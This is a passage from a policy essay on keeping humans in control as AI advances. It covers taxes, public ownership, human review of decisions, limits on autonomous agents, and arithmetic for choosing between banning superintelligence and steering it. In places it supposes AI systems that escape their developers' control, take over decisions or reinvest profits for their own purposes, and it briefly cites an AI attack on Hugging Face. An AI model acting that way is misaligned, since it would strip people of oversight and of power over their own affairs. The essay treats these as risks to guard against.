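The broadest measure is to stop taxing work more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker who earns $50,000 and a machine that costs $55,000 a year can do the same job. With a 25% tax on the wage and a 5% tax on the machine, the worker costs $62,500 and the machine $57,750, so the employer automates even though the machine costs more before tax. With a 15% tax on both, the worker costs $57,500 and the machine $63,250, so the employer keeps the worker. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes taxing labour and capital equally as part of Acemoglu's plan to prevent "so-so automation", which replaces people without making the economy much more productive.

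Economists disagree about how to make the tax rates more equal. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) oppose taxing robots and computing power for now because this would discourage investment. They report that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, and they would shift much of the burden to consumption, including AI services that people buy for themselves. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Yet Korinek suggests in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* that targeted taxes on technologies that only replace labour might help. Cutting taxes on wages and raising them on consumption would avoid most of this disagreement, since it would make workers cheaper to employ without making machines more expensive.

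Governments can also influence research directly. Korinek proposes that applicants for public research money assess how their work might affect different groups of workers, and that workers' representatives have a say when companies choose technology. Acemoglu and his co-authors would start with AI for health care and education. Public money could have a large effect there, because governments pay for many hospitals and most schools, and can refuse to buy software that replaces nurses or teachers. It would have less influence over the leading AI companies, which spend far more on research than public funders do.

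### When machines no longer need help

An AI system good enough to assist an expert may soon be good enough to replace her. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AI must be nearly flawless to work alone but can make mistakes and still be useful as an assistant. This is a good reason to expect people and AI to work together while AI is unreliable, but it weakens as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that the work of teachers, nurses and craftspeople is unsuited to full automation "at least at present".

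In chess, the period of cooperation was short. In the mid-2000s, people working with computers could beat the best programs playing alone. The programs then improved until their human partners had almost nothing to add.

The planner's choice changes in the same way if the technology that replaces workers improves. Suppose its output rises to 200, with pay still at 50 and owners receiving 150. Replacement now scores 250 against 166 for assistance, so even a planner who favours workers would choose it. She would do better to allow the automation and find some way to tax the owners. Taking 20 from them would give the workers 70, more than they would earn with the technology that assists them.

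In the newer version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering technology grow at first as progress devalues labour, then decline past a threshold, after which the best policy relies more on redistribution. Steering is also more beneficial in countries where welfare systems work badly. Korinek describes it as a way to gain time to build other institutions. If Restrepo is right that all the work needed for growth will eventually be automated, that time is limited, and workers would do well to use it to bargain for things that will outlast their jobs.

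### The capital behind an income of $30,000

Ownership is the most obvious of those things. Someone who lives on the returns from capital needs an amount equal to her income divided by the rate of return. For $30,000 a year at a real return of 4%, meaning 4% after inflation, that is

$30,000 / 0.04 = $750,000.

Norway's fund holds slightly over $300,000 per person, enough to pay each Norwegian about $12,000 a year on the same terms. The capital needed for 340 million Americans would be $255 trillion, about 40% more than all American households owned in 2025, including their homes. So no government could provide such an income today by sharing out existing wealth.

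If AI made capital much more productive, people would need less of it. At a return of 8%, $375,000 would provide $30,000 a year. But a fund that pays out its whole return cannot grow, and $30,000 would seem very small after 20 years of rapid economic growth. If the return were 4% and the payment had to rise by 2% a year, half the return would have to stay in the fund, and each person would need $1.5 million to start with the same $30,000.

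How early a government starts investing also matters. A fund with $75,000 per person that reinvested everything would take 59 years to reach $750,000 at a 4% annual return, but only about 16.5 years at 15%. If AI produces exceptional returns, a government that waits until they are obvious will have to buy shares at prices that already reflect them.

Cash transfers need no fund, but paying every American $30,000 a year would take about a third of 2025 national output. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines a smaller payment, worth 11% of output, or slightly under $10,000 per American. It calculates that AI profits could pay for this once AI was five to six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared. Raising the public share of those profits from 15% to about 33% would halve the required productivity.

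A government also has to choose what to tax, and the best choice may change. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a model where AI can do all essential work. In the model, as AI software becomes abundant, its share of income shrinks, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the scarce machinery it runs on, such as chips and robots. A token tax, which is a tax on the text that models produce, might therefore work at first but would eventually raise very little. A tax on machinery would keep raising revenue, as long as owners could not move the machinery abroad.

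Tax rates might also have to keep rising. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises some workers' pay and lowers others'. In this model, to leave everyone better off, the government has to tax the winners at a rate that increases as AI improves. Legislators would then have to keep raising taxes on the people who were gaining the most influence.

### Income that others can withdraw

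The same $30,000 can give people very different amounts of power, depending on how they receive it. A parliament can cut a cash payment in an ordinary budget. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits, so that it would shrink relative to the economy even if nobody abolished it.

A public fund is harder to abolish, but governments can withhold its income from people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut that year's payment by about half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, ruling that residents had no right to a dividend that the legislature had not funded.

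Personal ownership gives people a stronger legal claim. Under universal basic capital, each person would own shares that pay part of the profits from AI and other companies. Growiec and colleagues find that, of the policies they compare, only this one reduces inequality in ownership as well as in income. They add that people must not be able to sell the shares. When Russia privatised state companies from 1992, it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares, but many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of buyers gained control of much of the country's industry.

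| Arrangement | Who can stop the income | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfer | A legislature, in an ordinary budget | Nothing beyond their vote in elections |
| Public investment fund | A government, by keeping the returns | The companies it owns, but only through the government |
| Personal shares that people cannot sell | Company directors, or a state that confiscates them | The companies, if the shares carry votes |
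| Personal shares that people can sell | The same, and the owners themselves by selling | The same, until they sell |

Voting rights matter more for power than the size of the payment. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly a seventh of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. The public could own the other six-sevenths, collect most of the profits and still be unable to replace him. A government that wanted shares to protect people from subordination would have to ensure that the shares carried enough votes to dismiss directors and that no fund manager cast everyone's votes for them.

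Permits might give the public a different kind of leverage. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by Larsen and others in which governments cap the production of robots and computing power, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. They treat this as a capital tax combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build. If the permits also expired every few years, companies would regularly need voters' approval to renew them, as they now need the public's labour, and voters could refuse. This would work only while the state still answered to voters and could shut down unpermitted machines.

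None of these arrangements would help much if the owners stopped making the decisions. Growiec and colleagues describe a possible future in which managers hand authority to AI systems to win market share, and the systems reinvest the profits for their own purposes. Inequality among people might even fall, because everyone would depend on a human economy that was shrinking relative to the machine economy. A government that watched only the gap between rich and poor could miss this shift.

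### Which decisions could people keep?

Some laws already reserve decisions for people. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note. Such a rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to define AI to check whether a director is human. However, human directors can still approve whatever their software recommends.

Military decisions are harder to reserve for humans because there are so many of them. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a single act that is rare and clearly defined. The broader understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 would cover anything from choosing a target to ordering fuel. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start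 or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, policymakers will find it hard to tell which decisions most need a human.

One suggestion is to define control by what a person can still stop. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose conditions for "meaningful human control" of weapons include the power to suspend an attack. This works for a bombing raid that takes an hour but not for a ship's defences. If a ship first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres a second, its crew has 22 seconds to respond. In that case, people exercise control mainly by deciding when to switch on the automatic defences and what they may shoot at.

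In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling its restrictions too broad. The state's privacy regulator had already adopted milder rules, which employers must follow from January 2027. These allow automated dismissals but require employers to tell workers about the software and explain how they used it. The rules don't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so employers have a reason to claim that one did.

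Courts usually let software advise judges but not replace them. The preamble to the EU's AI Act states that final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity". In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as the estimate did not determine the sentence. But the company that made the program kept its formula secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant could check how the estimate was calculated.

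Legislatures already let only their members vote, but that does little to keep decisions in human hands. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The law was harmless, but his colleagues did not know whose text they were approving. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, openly announced an AI "minister" for public contracts in 2025. A ban on AI ministers would have stopped that appointment but not the Porto Alegre law. To keep control of its laws, a legislature would need to limit how much text its members could pass without time to study it, and require sponsors to explain in public what each clause does.

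### When approval is only a signature

California's privacy rules contain a useful test of whether a person, rather than software, is making a decision. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who receives a list of names and clicks "approve" fails the test, even if her employer calls her the decision-maker.

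She also seems to need enough time, which the insurer's reviewers did not have, and the ability to refuse without damaging her career. She will learn to approve if her employer investigates every refusal but never an approval.

The EU's Court of Justice has similarly looked beyond who signs a decision. In 2023 it considered a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks. The agency argued that the banks made the lending decisions. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily, so the law still applied to the agency even if a bank employee had signed the refusal.

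Regulators could also test reviewers directly. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A tax office could slip 100 decisions it knows to be wrong into the thousands its staff approve each week. If staff stopped only four of them, rather than, say, 85, the office would know that they were approving decisions without really checking them. The share of all decisions that staff reject would be a much worse guide, because a rate of 1% could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its decisions.

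Real human approval costs money, and people will sometimes overrule a machine that was right. A hospital might reasonably give up human approval of routine doses for these reasons. The case for keeping it is stronger where someone has to answer to the people affected, as in criminal sentencing, dismissals and war, because a person nobody can question or replace has the kind of power that makes others subordinate.

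### Tools without autonomy

Anthony Aguirre would intervene earlier, by limiting the kind of AI that companies may build. His 2025 essay Keep the Future Human defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (the ability to work in many fields) and intelligence. People could keep building powerful tools that have one or two of these properties. But the essay's website argues that nobody should build systems that are strong in all three until people can guarantee that those systems are secure.

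| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate |
| Program that predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High in its field |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Agent that runs a research laboratory | High | High | High |

Only the last of these would cross Aguirre's line. The proposal addresses subordination better than most bans do, because it targets the combination that lets a machine take over a whole job or office. A protein program, which lacks that combination, helps a scientist do more but can't choose her next project.

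Its main weakness is that a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent fairly easily, by giving it a goal, access to other programs and instructions to keep going until it finishes. Aguirre said in an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* that most current systems "sit there until you ask them to do something". That no longer describes the leading models well, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Regulators would therefore have to control how companies use models as well as which ones they train. Aguirre would back his limits on computing power with strict liability, so that anyone who built a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did, even if they had been careful.

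Critics of the proposal can also argue that competition favours autonomous systems. Arbel and colleagues write that making decisions no human reviews is "the entire point of delegation". Suppose a programming task has 100 steps and an AI system needs one minute for each. An agent would finish in an hour and 40 minutes. If the system had to wait half an hour after each step for a person to choose the next, the task would take almost 52 hours. A company that used only tools would lose to one that used agents, unless the law barred both from using agents.

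The advantage is much smaller where the work is slow. If each step were a laboratory experiment that took a day, waiting half an hour for a scientist's decision would add only about 2% to the total time. Drug companies and builders could therefore accept Aguirre's limit without losing much time. Software companies would have the strongest reason to break it, especially those using AI to build better AI.

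## When is a ban the better choice, and when is steering?

Aguirre's limit on autonomous systems is partly a ban and partly steering. His *Statement* (2026), published during the UN General Assembly in September, combines the two more openly. He asks every country to license AI systems before companies build or release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. Combining bans and steering makes sense because no single policy blocks every route to subordination.

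### Which policy blocks which route

| Policy | AI seizes control | Machines make workers unnecessary | People hand over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Strong protection while the ban holds | Little, because human-level systems stay legal | Some, because nobody can hand power to a superintelligence |
| Capability thresholds and waiting periods | Some, if tests reveal the danger | Little beyond extra time | Some, if people must be able to monitor a model |
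| Public ownership and taxes on capital | None | Protects income, and some power if shares carry votes | Little |
| Decisions reserved for people | Little | Keeps some people necessary | Strong, if reviewers have time and can refuse |

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that ControlAI's draft bill would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. This probably makes the bill easier to pass. But the AI it allows could include machines that do an accountant's or a soldier's job as well as a person does, at a lower price.

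Rules on ownership have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A citizen with voting shares in every AI company would be in a much better position if machines took her job, but her shares would be useless against a system that had escaped the control of all those companies.

Handover falls between the two. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't just as bad or worse. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use monitoring and aligned AI to keep misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. A ban would, as Mowshowitz argues, prevent a handover to superintelligence for as long as it held, but it would not stop an insurer from leaving its claims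 to ordinary AI agents, or a ministry from leaving its budgets to them.

Governments would therefore need rules on ownership and human roles whether they banned advanced AI or steered its development. The choice mainly affects the risk of losing control of a very capable system.

### How likely must a ban be to hold?

Suppose a ban on superintelligence has a probability h of holding. If it fails, the careful companies have stopped and less careful ones lead, so people permanently lose control with probability f. Under steering, they lose control with probability s. If the risk under a ban that holds is zero, the total risk under a ban is (1 − h)f. The ban is safer when

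(1 − h)f < s, which means h > 1 − s/f.

If s is 10% and f is 20%, the ban is safer when h, its chance of holding, is above 50%. If steering works better and s is only 5%, h must be above 75%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three probabilities. The table shows how high h must be for other values of s and f.

| Risk under steering (s) | Failed ban carries 10% risk | Failed ban carries 20% risk | Failed ban carries 40% risk |
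|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 10% | Any chance | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | Any chance | Any chance | 50% |

People who are very pessimistic about steering can prefer a ban even if they have little confidence that it will hold. If s is 90%, a ban with more than a 10% chance of holding is safer even if its failure means certain disaster. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that has little chance of being signed soon. Someone who puts s at 1% could reasonably reject a ban that was 90% likely to hold. People with such different estimates of s may agree about how well inspectors can find hidden chips and still disagree about the ban.

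Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A single estimate like this does not settle the choice between a ban and steering, because the formula requires separate figures for the risk under steering and the risk after a failed ban.

The formula also leaves out the danger that governments would abuse the powers they used to enforce a ban, even one that held. If this danger amounted to 5%, the ban in the first example would need a 67% chance of holding instead of 50%. The formula leaves out timing too, since a ban can hold for years and then fail. A ban with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 51% chance of lasting 13 years and a 36% chance of lasting 20. Researchers might use the years before it failed to make the failure less dangerous, in which case f could even be lower than s.

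The largest omission is what people would lose by not having the technology.

### How much risk are the benefits worth?

The economist Charles Jones compares the benefits of advanced AI with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, using the technology raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12%, and they should stop at once.

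As people grow richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption. They should stop developing AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the benefit of the growth. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Jones supposes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. In that case, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

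His second model has a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking. The number in brackets is γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Unlimited consumption at once |
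|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Falls faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Falls faster still (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because rich people gain little from becoming richer. Longer lives raise it much more, because years of life gained can offset years of life lost. Suppose steering carries a 10% risk and a permanent ban is certain to hold. On these figures, a government should choose the ban if AI would only make people richer, but should steer if AI would also double their lifespans.

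Giving more weight to the future makes the results more extreme. With unlimited consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, but rises to 91% if it does. Jones offers a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. This doubles the population, so someone who adds up everyone's well-being should accept a risk of up to 50%. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the method of adding up well-being rather than to accept such a risk.

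Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people feel that extinction is worse. The model also leaves out subordination, so if people lived for 200 years in great comfort under rulers they could not remove, it would count as a complete success. Anyone who minds that outcome should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

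He also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the new results, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the danger of an AI takeover, is much more willing to take risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

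Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom allows the quality of life to change after the launch, so his analysis could include subordination, although he does not include it. Suppose someone thinks a year without any say in how she is governed is worth half as much as a year of her present life. She should still accept a 94% risk of death to get 1,400 years. But if she would get only 60 years, they would be worth 30 of her present ones, which is less than she would have without the launch, so she should refuse even if the launch carried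 no risk of death. The case for accepting subordination in exchange for a longer life therefore depends heavily on how much longer that life would be.

Even if a high risk is acceptable, waiting may be better than launching immediately because it might reduce the danger. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by about two percentage points. Meanwhile, about 2.5% of people die of other causes, though a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. The gain and loss almost balance, and Bostrom calculates that the best delay is about eight months, compared with 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and no delay if it starts at 1%.

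These answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once engineers have a finished system to study but have not yet released it. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full deployment, usually for a few months to a few years.

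The length of that pause should depend on tests. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing increases the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly increases the risk, because the people in charge stop waiting once they think more safety is unnecessary. Letting tests set the length of the pause is much closer to steering by capability thresholds than to a ban. But a finished system may already be dangerous while engineers are studying it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and this weakens the case for hurrying to finish one.

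In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position Häggström calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has left future generations for later work, and counting them could reverse the result. If billions of people might live after us, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a delay of many decades. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best if future people are counted.

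Even among living people, the best date to launch advanced AI differs, because someone who is 80 and ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. An ageing head of state or company founder might therefore want to launch sooner than most people, which is a good reason not to leave the timing to either of them.

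### Would a ban hand the lead to rivals?

The formula assumes that a failed ban is more dangerous than steering because less careful developers take the lead. American politicians usually have China in mind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

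That claim is a much stronger argument against a ban in one country than against a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. Chinese companies learn from published methods and from the answers of American models. If American companies held back their new models for six more months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such a delay would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it.

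Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead over China more. Suppose each year's progress takes four times as much computing power as the last. A company that gave up half its computing power would then fall six months behind where it would otherwise have been. That would erase almost the whole lead, unless Chinese companies also slowed down because they had less to copy. According to ChinaTalk, limits on companies' inputs and methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

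A permanent ban in the United States alone is different because any lead eventually runs out. Chinese companies would slow down once they had nothing new to copy, but they could continue. Bostrom adds that a ban might exempt national security, which would move the work from companies to the military and make it more secret. Either possibility would increase f.

Rivals are a problem for steering too. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that no lead will ever feel large enough, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. One way to get ahead is to let AI speed up AI research, which a slowdown is supposed to limit.

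An agreement that included China would solve much of this problem, but such an agreement is unlikely. President Trump opposes global rules on AI, and the Chinese experts whom Qi quotes in Global Times see both the American call to slow down and the refusal to stop as attempts to contain China. If Chinese officials share this view, they are unlikely to admit American inspectors.

Miotti proposes a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and use deterrence and the West's control of advanced chips to prevent others from building it. These measures, like the threats in the MIRI draft treaty, would be much less reliable against China than against a small country. A ban that includes both America and China is therefore much more likely to pass the break-even test than one America adopts alone.

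### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause. Once the pause ended, developers could use all the improvements at once, and AI might advance more explosively than it would have without one. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

The jump could be very large. Suppose a ban limits only the size of training runs and lasts five years. If better methods cut the computation needed to train a model threefold each year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, and the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year, the improvements multiply to

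3⁵ × 2⁵ = 7,776.

On the day the ban ended, developers could train a model as if they had nearly 8,000 times the computing power they had when it began.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because researchers often need large training runs to discover which methods work. If those runs were banned, algorithms would improve more slowly, and companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. Governments could reduce the jump further by limiting chip production and research directly, as the MIRI draft treaty would, but those limits are among the most intrusive parts of a ban.

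The authorities could also end the ban gradually. If they raised the limit threefold every six months, developers would take about four years to use everything they had stored up, and inspectors could examine each generation of models on the way. The danger of a sudden jump is therefore a better argument against a fixed end date than against a pause. But a gradual return works only if developers still obey the limit when each could gain a great deal by exceeding it.

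Sterri and Skjelbred warn that banning only deployment could cause a similar jump. Releasing the models suddenly would put more people out of work at once than releasing them gradually.

### Could steering turn into a ban in time?

Supporters of steering can argue that a government does not have to choose now, because it could set thresholds, watch the test results and impose a ban if they were bad. Bostrom gives two reasons to wait before seeking a pause. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they need it. And if nobody heeds campaigners who demand a pause and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning.

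The plan depends on how much warning the government gets. Common Dreams reports that Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, while Representative Ansari says action "can't wait until 2027". If they are even roughly right, a country that starts negotiating a treaty only after an alarming test will be too late. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force after governments began signing it in 1993, and they had spent much longer negotiating it.

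A national halt could be much faster if the law already allowed one. Officials could order a company to stop training within days if they knew where its chips were and had the authority to switch them off. Without such a law, they would first have to persuade a legislature, while the company argued that the test was faulty and that its competitors were still working.

Waiting would also make a ban harder to enforce as algorithms and chips improve. Miotti warns in Persuasion that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. AI companies would have more money for lobbying, and people would have less power to demand a ban if machines had already taken over much of their work.

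A government that chooses steering can keep a ban available by preparing for it early. It could register large groups of chips, place inspectors in the leading companies, pass a law that lets officials halt training, and start discussing with other governments how they would respond to a serious warning. These measures would cost far less than a ban and would also help with ordinary regulation. Without such preparation, people who support steering because they expect to be able to stop later are probably too optimistic.

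### Which mistake could people undo?

A government that bans superintelligence can repeal the ban if it later learns that people could have built it safely, but if it steers development instead and people permanently lose control, they cannot correct the mistake. This favours a ban, especially for anyone very unsure about the risks, because a few years of waiting might show whether people can build superintelligence safely.

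But an unnecessary ban would also do some permanent harm. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and repealing the ban would not bring back those whom AI could have saved. At first, AI could have saved only a fraction of them, because new medicines need long trials and then take time to reach patients around the world. That fraction could become large if the ban lasted for decades and AI could slow ageing.

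Bans can also outlast the reasons for them. The United States prohibited civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the rule was still in force 50 years later, although engineers had found ways to make aircraft quieter. Bostrom fears that a short pause on AI could likewise harden into a permanent ban. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors may do the same. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they personally lose little by waiting. Competition between countries would normally limit such delays, but a strict worldwide ban would remove that competition.

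The organisation that enforced the ban might be harder to abolish than the ban itself. Bostrom warns that a tightly enforced global prohibition could eventually lead to some form of global totalitarianism. If two governments ran the ban, as in the MIRI draft, people elsewhere might be unable to end it even after the danger had passed.

Lawmakers who ban advanced AI development can choose whether the ban expires or continues if they do nothing. If it expires every five years unless they renew it, an unnecessary ban will probably end sooner, but a deadlocked legislature could let a necessary one lapse. If it continues until they vote to lift it, a necessary ban would survive a deadlock, but an unnecessary one could delay useful technology for years. Someone who thinks that people could not recover from a loss of control should still prefer the second rule.
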